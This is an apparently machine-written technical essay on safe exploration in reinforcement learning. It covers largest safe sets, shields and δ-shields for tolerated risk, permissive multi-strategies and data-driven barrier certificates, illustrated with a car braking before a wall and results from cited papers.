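# Safe exploration: why a larger set of safe actions allows more data collection and richer behaviour

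## Safe exploration and the case for a large safe set

Safe exploration requires a system that learns by acting to stay safe during learning as well as afterwards. The problem arises for any machine that learns from its own experience and can do damage while learning, such as a robot arm beside a worker or a drone learning to fly in wind. Such a system can gather data only through safe actions, but it needs data to learn which actions are safe. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge that keeps learning systems out of real-world use.

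One proposal is for the designer to work out the largest set of provably safe ways to behave and let the system choose freely among them, rather than restrict it to one. The hope is that a larger set permits more data collection and more complex behaviour. Parts of this are close to obvious, but the proposal rests on several separate claims about sets, models and data, and seeing which of them could fail requires a fairly exact definition of "safe".

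### States, strategies and learned models

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers describe these systems in nearly the same way, but often use different terms. The state is everything about the system and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as a car's position and speed. An action is anything the system can choose to do at a given moment, such as braking, coasting or turning the wheel. A strategy, which many papers call a policy or controller, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The dynamics are the function f that gives the next state s′ from the present state s and the action a, written s′ = f(s, a). Gusts and bumps also affect real machines, so f often takes a disturbance as a third input, as it does in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026).

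A Markov decision process adds a goal to this setup. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a system tries actions and observes the results to find a strategy with a high total reward, often without knowing f.

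When f is unknown, a system can estimate it from recorded triples of state, action and next state. A common tool is the Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function from data and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. This uncertainty is small near measurements and, far from all of them, returns to the level the user assumed at the start. For safety work, the uncertainty is at least as useful as the prediction, because a safety check has to cover what the machine might do as well as what it will probably do. A system that learns its behaviour or its model of its surroundings partly from data is called a learning-enabled system.

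A safety constraint is a condition that has to hold at every moment, such as a car staying out of the wall or a drone keeping its height. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three strengths of constraint. A hard constraint always holds. A probabilistic constraint holds with at least a stated probability. A soft constraint only discourages violations, for instance through a penalty or a cap on the expected total of violations over a run. Reinforcement learning usually uses the cap, in a formulation called a constrained Markov decision process. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to this for dangerous settings, since the average can stay under the cap while a single run ends in catastrophe. The case for a large safe set concerns hard and probabilistic constraints, where someone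 has to prove that strategies meet the constraint before the system may use them.

### Safety while the system is still learning

Safe exploration requires every strategy the system tries while learning to be safe, whereas safe reinforcement learning in general requires this only of the final strategy. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) call this the essential difference between the two in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*.

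How much the difference matters depends on where the learning happens. A robot can fall a thousand times in a simulator without harm and may still learn to walk well. Yang and colleagues grant that an accurate simulator, or a very large stock of recorded data, removes the need for safe exploration. But they think such simulators are rare for robots and cars, whose physics is complicated and whose data are scarce. A strategy trained in a simulator also faces uncertainty when it continues learning in the field, outside the region it was trained to handle. Brunke and colleagues give two practical reasons for safety during learning: crashes break expensive hardware, and avoiding them can help learning converge.

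Researchers differ on how strict the safety requirement should be. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to minimise failures during training. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, promise safety only after learning, and recommend their method for machines whose failures are costly but not critical. Yang and colleagues want no violations at all, and they do not allow anyone to halt the run just before a violation once the system has started to act. This is realistic, since a car on a motorway cannot stop the traffic while it chooses its next action. An action is therefore safe only if it leaves the system with another safe action afterwards, and another after that.

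### States that obey the constraint and are still doomed

Suppose a car is two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but it is certain to crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to distinguish states that obey a constraint now from states in which the machine can keep obeying it.

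Their tutorial opens with a real case that follows the same logic with a larger margin. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. An aircraft thousands of feet up can be seconds away from the point where no manoeuvre will save it, so a system that waited until the constraint "do not touch the ground" was close to failing would act too late.

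Forbidding every action that immediately violates the constraint is not enough to keep a system safe. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that an action that looks harmless can lead, several steps later, to a state where every available action violates the constraint.

Heim and colleagues built a toy version small enough to check by hand. A spaceship is either in one of four positions above the ground or in a fifth state, crashed. At each step it can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or let itself fall, and gravity is stronger near the ground. In three of the positions, the ship can avoid a crash forever. In the fourth, it has not yet crashed, but neither thruster level is strong enough to prevent it.

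### The largest safe set and the safe action set

Write C for the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the constraint now. A set S inside C is controlled invariant if from every state in S at least one action leads back into S:

for every s ∈ S there is an action a with f(s, a) ∈ S.

A system that starts in a controlled-invariant set S can stay there forever, because every state in S has an action that keeps the system in S. Any union of controlled-invariant sets is also controlled invariant, since each state can use the same action as before. The union of all controlled-invariant sets of safe states is therefore the largest such set, Ω. This largest safe set, also called the maximal controlled-invariant set or viability kernel, contains exactly the states from which some strategy keeps the system safe forever. Every controlled-invariant set S of safe states satisfies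 S ⊆ Ω ⊆ C, and the states in C but outside Ω are the doomed ones.

The shape of Ω depends on the dynamics as much as on the obstacles. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed Ω in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* for a small vehicle on a race track, with position, heading, speed and turning rate as the state. For a fixed heading, the safe positions fill most of the track at low speed and shrink inwards from the edges as the speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

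From Ω follows a set of permitted actions in each state. The safe action set is

A_safe(s) = {a : f(s, a) ∈ Ω},

the actions after which the system can still stay safe. If the dynamics are random, Oh and colleagues require that every possible outcome of the action lie in Ω. They then define the safe strategies as those that choose only from A_safe(s) in every state of Ω. Nothing else about the strategy matters. It can be clumsy or half-trained, it can pick at random, it can change its mind at every step, and it still never leaves Ω. For a learner this is a great convenience, since early in training its choices are likely to be bad ones.

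The number of safe actions varies from state to state, and Heim and colleagues propose using it (or, for continuous actions, the size of the set of safe actions) to measure how safe a state is. In one of the three safe positions of their spaceship, only one of the three actions avoids a crash, and from there the ship can no longer reach the other safe positions. The definition of Ω includes this position because it guarantees only safety, not the ability to explore. A learner there would repeat the same action with the same result forever and learn nothing more about how the ship flies.

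A designer who is unsure cannot always err on the side of caution by removing a few more actions from the safe set. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) shows that the full set of safe state-action pairs is the largest constraint a designer can usefully place on a strategy, but that an arbitrary subset of it may not work as a constraint. If the designer removes the spaceship's one remaining action, for example, the ship is in a safe position but has no allowed action. A smaller set must be closed in the same sense as the full one, meaning that every state its actions lead to must also have an action in the set.

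All of this assumes that the designer knows f. A designer who does not must use an uncertain model, which gives a range of possible next states for each state and action instead of a single one. Yang and colleagues admit a state-action pair only if every next state in that range also has an admissible action. Narrower ranges allow more pairs to pass this test. The certified set therefore depends on what the designer knows about the machine, while Ω depends only on the machine itself. As long as the true next state always lies within the model's range, the certified set is contained in Ω.

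Limits on computation can shrink the certified set further. Schoellig and colleagues explain that the method that comes closest to finding all of Ω works on a grid over the state space, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Methods that need less computation generally cover only part of Ω. When engineers talk about enlarging the safe set, they nearly always mean enlarging the certified set, which doesn't change the machine's real limits.

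### A car, a wall and uncertain brakes

A car is 50 m from a wall and approaching it at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its engineer knows only that full braking slows the car at a rate between 4 and 8 m/s². A car with speed v and braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the same formula to compute Ω for a robot heading for a wall. A state belongs to Ω exactly when the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2b).

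Braking immediately passes the safety check. In the worst case, the brakes slow the car at 4 m/s², so it stops in 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m, just at the wall. This leaves no margin, so full braking is the only action the engineer can certify.

If the car instead coasts for one second at constant speed, it covers 20 m and has 30 m left. To stop in that distance, it must brake at 20²/(2 × 30) = 6.67 m/s². The car may be able to brake that hard, because its limit could be anywhere from 4 to 8 m/s², though most of that range is below 6.67. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s. So the engineer has to forbid coasting, even though it might be safe.

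What the car may do at 50 m thus depends on the braking that the engineer can guarantee:

| Guaranteed braking | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Longest coast the engineer can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | none |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 0.5 s |
| 6.67 m/s² | 30 m | 1 s |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 1.25 s |

A car travelling at 20 m/s can't stop in time if it is less than 25 m from an obstacle, even with the best brakes in the range. If it is more than 50 m away, it can stop in time even with the worst. Between those distances, whether the car is safe depends on how strong its brakes are, which the engineer could find out.

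Gentle tests can supply it. At 5 m/s the car needs at most 3.125 m to stop, even with the weakest brakes in the range, so a braking test at that speed is safe on any open stretch of road. If the car stops in 1.8 m, its braking is 6.94 m/s², which is more than the 6.67 m/s² it needs to coast for a second on its next approach and still stop before the wall. Its safe action set at 50 m has then grown from one action to at least two, although the car and the wall haven't changed.

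That last step uses braking measured at 5 m/s to predict braking at 20 m/s, where hot brakes or a worn tyre might perform worse. The measured value exceeds the required one by only 0.28 m/s². If braking could weaken by more than about 0.018 m/s² for each additional metre per second of speed, the test would not show that the car can brake hard enough at 20 m/s, and the car would first need tests at 10 and 15 m/s. Some assumption about how braking changes with speed is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues prove that a safe set already as large as the current model allows can grow only if data from inside it also give information about what lies outside, which requires the dynamics to be continuous in some sense. The engineer has to supply that assumption, since the low-speed tests cannot confirm it.

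### The argument in four premises

*Data-Driven Permissible Safe Control with Barrier Certificates* (Mazouz, Skovbekk and colleagues, 2024) states most explicitly that a larger safe set is better for a learning system. Its method computes a large set of safe strategies from data because "a rich strategy space enables additional data collection and complex behaviors while remaining safe."

Their notion of safety is probabilistic and covers a fixed number of steps. A strategy is permissible if, from every starting state in a given set, it keeps the system within the safe region for that number of steps with at least a required probability. To call a system safe, they point out, one permissible strategy is enough. They want many because of what a learning-enabled system can do with the choice. Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises:

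1. A designer can certify a whole set of strategies, and not just one.
2. A larger set gives the system access to more useful data.
3. More data improve the model, and a better model enlarges the set.
4. A larger set contains better and more varied behaviour.

The car is a simple case that illustrates all of them, but its safe set was easy to certify because the engineer could check each action against a single formula. When disturbances are random and the model comes from data, it is much less clear that one can certify every strategy in a large set at once, including those that mix actions in unforeseen ways.

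A larger safe set doesn't necessarily provide better data, because learning depends on whether the set contains informative actions, and size is at most a rough guide to that. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the car had exactly one certified action, a full stop. That action provided the best data available because it measured the brakes at the speed that matters, with no need to extrapolate from gentle tests. Size is still relevant, since the spaceship also had only one safe action but had nothing left to learn from it.

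The least controversial of the four claims is that better knowledge tends to enlarge the certified set. When the ranges of possible outcomes are narrower, more state-action pairs pass the check. But more data may not narrow the ranges where it matters. For example, a thousand more stops from 5 m/s would add very little.

The claim about behaviour differs from the others because it gives a reason to want a large safe set even for a machine that has stopped learning. Hobbs and colleagues say that a designer should generally want the safe set to be as large as possible, and Yang and colleagues say that a system confined to a very small one is safe but useless, because it cannot get any task done. If coasting for a second lets the car arrive sooner, an engineer who can certify only braking has to accept a longer trip. A larger set also contains more bad strategies, such as coasting for no reason,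 so it can improve the best available behaviour without improving what the system actually does.

There are therefore two separate arguments for a large safe set. The first is that a larger set yields better data and so a better model, which in turn helps to enlarge the set. The second is that a larger set allows richer behaviour, which improves performance. Someone who doubts one of these arguments can still want a larger set because of the other.

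### Where the argument is circular

The safe set depends on a model, which the system must learn from data collected by taking actions inside the safe set. A system that followed this as a procedure would have to start with something it does not yet have.

Yang and colleagues state that safe exploration is almost impossible with no model at all, because the system could find out which actions are dangerous only by taking them. In the car example, the engineer knew from the outset that the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s². If that lower limit were zero, the brakes might do nothing, so no state in which the car moves towards the wall would pass the check, at any distance. The car could stand still, but that would provide no data about the brakes. Any lower limit above zero, even 0.1 m/s², is enough to begin, because the car can then approach very slowly, brake, measure the deceleration, and approach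 a little faster next time.

This suggests that the circle is harmless if the system starts with some knowledge, provided that knowledge permits at least one informative action. An initial safe set, meaning states and actions that the designer knows to be safe before any exploration, serves the same purpose. Either way, the first knowledge comes from outside the loop, from physics, an earlier machine or a human operator, and the loop can only build on it. Brunke and colleagues note more generally that safety guarantees can derive only from the assumptions built into the problem. The loop also may never reach all of Ω. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) notes that some safe strategies are disconnected from the known ones, and a cautious learner cannot discover them because it would first have to try strategies that might be unsafe.

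Mazouz and colleagues avoid this circularity because their method starts from an existing dataset. They compute the set of permissible strategies from independent samples of state, action and next state. They leave open how to gather those samples safely, and samples spread evenly over all states and actions would include some that the resulting certificate forbids. That may be fine in a laboratory or a simulator, but a machine that has to learn in the field needs to collect its data safely, which is the problem the large safe set was supposed to help with. They list online safe exploration as future work.

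## Permitting many strategies instead of one

To certify a single strategy, an engineer must prove that it keeps the machine safe. The first premise requires this proof for every strategy in a large set. Checking them one by one is impractical, since even ten states with three actions each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies, not counting strategies that choose actions randomly or depend on past states.

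The usual way around this is to list the permitted actions for each state and allow any strategy that uses only those actions. The list is short, and a learner can quickly check a proposed action against it. But the list also allows strategies that follow one safe strategy in some states and a different one in others. The engineer has to know that these mixtures are safe too, and whether they are depends on how strict the safety requirement is.

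### Supervisors, multi-strategies and shields

The aim of permitting as much as possible goes back at least to the 1980s, when the control theorists Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed supervisory control. Their theory concerns systems that move from event to event, such as production lines. A supervisor can disable some events, such as a machine starting a new part, but not others, such as the machine breaking down. It does not choose which of the remaining events happens next. Ramadge and Wonham showed that if the supervisor can observe every event, one of the supervisors that enforce the specification is maximally permissive, meaning that it allows every sequence of events that any of the others allows.

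Computer scientists reached a similar idea by treating control as a game. The controller picks an action, the environment picks one of that action's possible outcomes, and the controller wins if the game never reaches a bad state. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz wrote about permissive strategies for such games in 2002, and in 2009 Bouyer and colleagues proposed measuring permissiveness by assigning a penalty to each blocked action.

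Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, extended this to systems that involve chance. They compute a multi-strategy, which gives the controller a set of actions in each state instead of just one. A multi-strategy is sound if every strategy that complies with it meets the requirement. In their running example, a robot has to reach its goal in at most five moves on average. The best strategy averages 3.5 moves, but the robot can also start in another direction and still average five, so a sound multi-strategy can allow both directions. They wanted this freedom for robustness, so that the robot has another action to use if one becomes unavailable while it is running.

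*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) was an early proposal to use the freedom to choose among safe strategies for learning. In one of its test cases, a robot crosses a grid while a janitor moves around at random. The robot has a correct model of the janitor's movements, but it can only learn how much fuel each surface requires by driving over it. The method first computes a safe set of strategies, then lets a standard learning algorithm explore within that set. If the result is not good enough, the method computes a new safe set and the robot learns again.

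For the janitor grid, the first set already contained a strategy with the lowest fuel cost of any safe strategy. In a second case, where an explorer has to keep in radio contact, the best strategy in the first set had a cost of 113.3. After three sets, the best cost was 57.3, against an optimum of 54.5. So a safe and fairly large set can still leave out the best strategies.

*Shield* is now the common name for a mechanism that enforces such a set while the system runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes placing a shield either before the learner, where it gives the learner a list of allowed actions, or after the learner, where it replaces any unsafe action the learner proposes. In both positions, the shield must prevent all unsafe behaviour and interfere as little as possible. Control engineers use safety filters for the same job. They call a filter least restrictive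 if it changes an action only when that action could take the system out of Ω, the largest safe set.

### Why absolute safety has a largest set

If the model is known and the system must never fail, whatever the disturbances, a shield can permit exactly the actions in A_safe(s). This shield is correct because any strategy that uses only those actions keeps the system in Ω.

It also blocks nothing that a safe strategy could use. An action outside A_safe(s) has at least one possible outcome outside Ω, and from there no strategy can rule out a failure. Any strategy that takes the action in a state it can reach is therefore unsafe, and blocking the action costs no safe strategy. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, define a maximally permissive strategy as one that includes every winning strategy, and this shield implements it. (It is also why a filter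 of this kind need not cost any performance, as Oh and colleagues prove.)

The argument works because the shield can check each action separately. Whether an action is safe in one state does not depend on what the strategy does, or would have done, in any other state, so an agent can switch between safe strategies from one state to the next and remain safe.

This requires the state to contain everything the constraint depends on. Cano and colleagues study constraints on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for a car whose recorded state is only its position. An acceleration limit involves three successive positions, so a shield that has access only to the current one cannot enforce it. They prove that, in this setting, a shield for a constraint on the k-th derivative of position must store k positions, including the current one, and that storing k is enough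 to make it maximally permissive again.

Absolute safety is often too strict a requirement. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out that a shield for absolute safety blocks every action that could ever lead to a bad state, however small the chance. On a slippery floor, that can be nearly every action, and in some systems every strategy has some chance of failing. Designers of such systems have to tolerate some risk, which changes the mathematics.

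### A tolerated risk is a shared budget

Permitting every action that some safe strategy uses can also permit an unsafe strategy. In a small example from Junges and colleagues, a system chooses between a and b in one state and between c and d in another, and the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.3. Choosing a and c gives a probability of 0.36, while the other three combinations are safe. Those three use all four actions between them, so permitting every action they use also permits a together with c.

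The engineer can drop a or c from the list, which also rules out some safe strategies, or record which combinations of actions conflict. Junges and colleagues prove that the number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states, and conclude that an exact description of all safe strategies is probably infeasible. They also mention that, in theory, memory could keep a strategy from combining conflicting actions.

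Heck and colleagues show that memory is not always enough. In their example, the system moves from a start state to s₁ or s₂, each with probability 0.5. Both states offer a safe action and a risky action that always leads to failure. The tolerated failure probability is 0.5.

| Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 |
| risky | safe | 0.5 |
| safe | risky | 0.5 |
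| risky | risky | 1 |

Three of the four strategies are safe, but no shield can allow all three and still stop the fourth. Suppose the system arrives in s₁ and proposes the risky action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe strategy in the second row. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the risky action in s₂ to prevent the outcome in the last row, and that interferes with the safe strategy in the third row.

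A shield can't work out a strategy's failure probability from the history of one run, because that probability depends on all the paths the system might have taken. A run that visits s₁ never visits s₂, so its history doesn't show what the strategy would have done in s₂.

Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for every tolerated failure probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with five states in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive. Other models may still have such a shield, and when the tolerated probability is zero, the shield for absolute safety is both safe and maximally permissive.

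It also applies only to shields that work without knowing the strategy. Someone who could inspect a whole strategy in advance could calculate its failure probability and accept all three good strategies. But a learner changes its strategy constantly, so the inspector would have to repeat the calculation after every update. A certified set was attractive because it made this unnecessary.

I think of the tolerance as a budget that the whole strategy has to share.

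Permitting a risky action in one place uses up some of the allowed risk, which a safe strategy might have used elsewhere. Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form. An engineer can still certify a large set of strategies, but there may be no largest set.

### Shields for a tolerated risk

The most practical response is the δ-shield from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020). For each action, the shield uses the lowest failure probability that the system can still achieve after taking it. It permits the action if δ times this probability is no more than the lowest such probability among the available actions. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, the shield permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits every action. Jansen and colleagues suggest that designers lower δ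 whenever learning stalls, to permit more actions, and restore it once the learner makes progress.

In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, the learner won 84% of its training games with the shield, up from 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, because a shield that looked ten steps ahead could not stop the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

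However, a δ-shield does not bound the total risk. Heck and colleagues use a model in which the system passes two decision points and then faces an unavoidable 10% chance of failure. At each decision point it can take a safe action or a risky one that fails 10% of the time. One risky action brings the total to 19%, which is less than twice 10%, so a shield with δ = 0.5 permits it at both points. A strategy that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. The shield evaluates each action assuming the system will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but does not enforce this. Jansen and colleagues discuss assuming the worst later choices instead, but such a shield may become too restrictive and can leave the system in a state with no permitted action.

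Heck and colleagues propose two shields that track risk along the whole run. Their optimistic shield assumes that the strategy takes the safest actions on every path it did not follow. At each step, it multiplies the probability of the path taken so far by how much riskier the proposed action is than the safest one, and adds the result to a running total. It intervenes only when the total exceeds the allowance. This shield never blocks a safe strategy, but it can permit an unsafe one. In the example with s₁ and s₂, the risky action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either state, which is just within the allowance. The shield therefore permits the risky action in both states, although a strategy that takes it in both is certain to fail.

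The pessimistic shield assumes the worst case on every path the run did not follow, and permits risk only once the strategy has behaved safely enough to offset that assumption. In the example, it blocks both risky actions. It is always safe, but it blocks some strategies that would have been acceptable.

Between these two are the saturated shields. A safe shield is saturated if allowing any additional strategy would make it unsafe. One saturated shield for the example permits the risky action in s₁ and blocks it in s₂, and another does the reverse. A shield can also permit the risky action with probability up to p in s₁ and up to 1 − p in s₂. The worst case is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p between 0 and 1, so even this tiny model has infinitely many saturated shields, and none allows everything that another allows.

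Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that produces one. To get close to one, they start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of choices the system has proposed and permit each one if the shield remains safe. The order matters, since a useless choice early in the log can use up allowance that a useful later choice needs. The procedure also works while the system is running, with updates between episodes.

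They compared the shields on several simulated tasks. The figures below are for a slippery corridor with a pit, where the tolerated failure probability is 20%. The greedy agent pursues reward and ignores safety, and the random agent picks actions uniformly.

| Shield | Greedy agent: failures | Greedy agent: actions allowed | Random agent: failures | Random agent: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
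| None | 12.5% | all | 73.3% | all |
| Absolute safety | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 11.6% |
| δ-shield (additive) | 12.5% | 73.5% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Optimistic | 12.5% | 100% | 72.9% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 12.5% | 96.8% | 20.0% | 21.5% |

The greedy agent stays within the 20% limit without a shield, so an ideal shield would block none of its actions. The absolute-safety and pessimistic shields blocked 98% of them. The optimistic shield did not interfere with the greedy agent, but it did not interfere with the random agent either, which fell into the pit almost as often as it did with no shield. Only the shield built from a log kept to the limit and also used the risk that the limit allows, though it still blocked nearly four in five of the random agent's actions.

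The additive δ-shield in the table limits the extra risk of an action by a fixed amount, whereas the original version limits it by a factor. In these tasks, the original would block every risky action for every δ above 0, because some strategy in each task never fails and any multiple of zero risk is zero. The additive version often behaved either like the shield for absolute safety or like no shield. In a power-management task it blocked nothing, and the greedy agent failed 47.9% of the time despite a limit of 5%. It sometimes did well by luck, as in the larger of two drone-delivery tasks, where the limit was 20%. There it allowed 91.5% of the greedy agent's actions at a failure rate of 13.9%, while the shield built from a log allowed 74.3%.

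Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows every transition probability, and they built each logged shield from a million steps of the agent's behaviour. Both conditions matter for a system that has to learn in the field. Their method shows how much freedom a designer can certify with a complete model, but such a system starts safe exploration without one.

### The critical set

The shields discussed so far must work for any strategy. If the designer knows which strategy the shield will supervise, most of the boundary between safe and unsafe actions no longer matters. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* makes this precise for absolute safety. A nominal strategy proposes an action, and the controller takes the closest action that the constraint permits. The paper examines which constraints lead to the same behaviour as the full set of safe state-action pairs.

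When the car is 50 m from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, and can brake at no more than 4 m/s², only full braking is safe. If the nominal strategy proposes 3 m/s², the nearest safe action differs from it by 1 m/s². The constraint must therefore exclude every unsafe action within 1 m/s² of the proposal, which means any braking from 2 m/s² up to, but not including, 4 m/s². These actions make up the critical set for this state. Braking at 1 m/s² is also unsafe, but a constraint that wrongly permits it does no harm, because the controller picks the permitted action closest to the proposal, and 4 m/s² is closer than 1 m/s².

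The theorem generalises this. A constraint that contains the best safe actions produces the right behaviour from every state in Ω if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. Such a constraint may leave out many safe actions and even include unsafe ones.

In an experiment with a simulated hovering craft, a constraint learned from 20 episodes (196 samples) with a fixed nominal strategy underestimated the full safe set by 43%. Even so, the resulting actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the action range on average. The craft crashed four times during the experiment, so the exploration was not strictly safe.

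A large safe set can therefore be a waste of effort for a machine with a fixed job, but this depends on the nominal strategy staying the same. If the strategy changes, so does the critical set, and a previously harmless error can become fatal. In a second experiment, the nominal strategy picked actions at random, so every unsafe action available in a state of Ω was critical and the learner had to recover nearly the whole safe set. A system that is still exploring is closer to this second case because nobody knows in advance what it will try. This is a good reason to want a safe set that is correct everywhere, especially for learners.

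### What "larger" can mean

The most reliable way to compare two sets of strategies is by inclusion, where one set is larger if it contains everything in the other and more. Under absolute safety, this is all a designer needs, because they can keep combining safe constraints until nothing safe is left out. When some risk is tolerated, combining two safe shields may produce an unsafe one. For example, joining the shield that permits the risky action in s₁ with the one that permits it in s₂ gives a shield that permits both, which may exceed the tolerated risk. Inclusion then leaves many maximal sets and no way to choose between them.

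A number can compare any two sets of permitted actions, but the result depends on what one counts. Heck and colleagues report the share of an agent's actions that a shield allows. In the corridor, the same shield for absolute safety scored 2.0% with the greedy agent and 11.6% with the random one, so the figure depends on the agent as much as on the shield. Counting permitted actions over all states can mislead in a different way. Junges and colleagues found that highly permissive sets often confined the system to a small part of its state space, because their solver could permit every action in states that the system would never reach. A set can therefore score high on this count while letting the learner visit very few states, which limits the data it can collect.

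Penalties avoid some of this. Dräger and colleagues let the designer assign a penalty for blocking each action and look for the sound multi-strategy with the lowest total. A static penalty adds up the individual penalties over all states, including those the system never visits. A dynamic penalty weights them by how often the system would meet the blocked action, assuming the worst case among the strategies that comply. A designer who mainly wants data can also set a higher penalty for blocking an informative action.

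Finding the best multi-strategy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. If the multi-strategy may block actions at random, there may be no best one. Dräger and colleagues describe a system that can stay where it is or leave, and that must leave eventually. Blocking "stay" with any probability above zero is enough to ensure this, but never blocking it is not, so every solution can be made slightly more permissive by blocking "stay" less often.

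Allowing more actions can also raise the cost of reaching the goal. Brihaye and Goeminne (2025), in *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, treat this cost and the penalty for blocked actions separately, and compute the combinations in which neither can be lowered without raising the other. A designer then has to decide how much extra cost to accept in exchange for blocking fewer actions.

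Keeping the safe set as large as possible is therefore sufficient advice only when safety must be absolute. Mazouz and colleagues tolerate a stated failure probability and find their set by greedy pruning, so they need another reason to prefer one large set over another. In the example with s₁ and s₂, a designer who doesn't restrict how often the system takes the risky action can permit it in only one of the two states. If the aim is to learn, the designer should choose the state where the system would learn more from the action, which can't be determined from the size of the set, however it is measured.

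## Computing permissible strategies from data

Mazouz and colleagues tolerate some risk, so they have to manage the shared risk budget. They limit in advance how much risk any single step may add and list every action within that limit. Any strategy that uses only listed actions meets the requirement, however it mixes them.

The inputs are a dataset, the region the system must stay in, a set of starting states, a number of steps N and a required safety probability p. The engineer must also know the distribution of the random noise that is added to the unknown dynamics f at each step.

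### From data to transition probabilities

A Gaussian process estimates f from the data. With a stated probability, the true value lies within α·σ of its prediction, where σ is the standard deviation for that state and action. The factor α grows as the engineer demands more certainty. It also depends on an assumed limit on how irregular f can be, so the error bound is wrong if that limit is wrong.

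Next, the method divides the safe region into cells and the range of actions into intervals. It can only permit or forbid a whole interval of actions for a whole cell. If one action in the interval is dangerous from one state in the cell, the method may have to forbid the entire interval for that cell.

For each pair, the method then bounds the probability of moving into every other cell and of leaving the region. It runs all the states and actions in the pair through the learned model, which gives a patch of predicted next states, and shifts the patch by the possible noise and model error. Shifts that put the whole patch inside a target cell count towards the lower bound for that cell, and shifts that make the patch touch the cell at all count towards the upper bound. More data reduces the model error, which brings the bounds closer.

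### A barrier that limits the risk of each step

A stochastic barrier function assigns every state a non-negative number, which equals 1 outside the safe region. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2024) introduced a version with a separate function for each cell. If the functions are polynomial or even linear, finding a good barrier can become a non-convex problem, which is hard to solve reliably. Mazouz and colleagues use one constant bᵢ per cell, which keeps the problem linear.

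The barrier has to satisfy two conditions. First, bᵢ is at most η in every cell that overlaps the starting set. Second, the expected value of the barrier after one step is at most bᵢ + β for every permitted pair and all transition probabilities within the bounds.

The guarantee follows in a few lines. The barrier starts at η or less, and its expected value rises by at most β per step, so after N steps the expected value is at most η + βN. Count a run that has left the region as staying at 1 from then on. Since the barrier is never negative elsewhere, the probability of having left cannot be greater than the expected value. So

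P(safe for N steps) ≥ 1 − (η + βN).

The experiments use N = 100 and p = 1 − 10⁻⁴, so η + 100β can be at most 0.0001. With η = 0, β can be at most 10⁻⁶. If the starting cells use half the allowance, β can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. Even with η = 0, a β of 10⁻⁵ would guarantee only 99.9%.

An action from a cell where the barrier is 0 passes this strict test only if its chance of leaving the region in the next step is at most one in a million. The noise in the experiments has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction, so even with a perfect model, the predicted next state has to be at least about 0.048 from the region's edge, which is nearly half the width of a cell.

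Because the method tests each pair separately, the list can't limit how often a strategy uses an action. An action with a risk of 1 in 20,000 would be safe enough to take once, but if the system can repeat it at every step, the method has to calculate the risk as if it will.

### Removing the worst pairs

The algorithm starts by permitting every pair, then searches for the barrier with the smallest η + βN under the least favourable transition probabilities. This formulation multiplies unknown barrier values by unknown probabilities, but a standard reformulation turns it into a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

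If the resulting guarantee is below p, the algorithm removes the pair that needs the largest β and computes a new barrier. It repeats this until the guarantee reaches p. Removing one pair at a time makes sense because a pair is often bad only because of what can happen afterwards, so removing it may make several others acceptable. If a cell loses its last interval, the algorithm reports failure, even if the system could have avoided that cell. A failure therefore does not prove that no permissible strategy exists.

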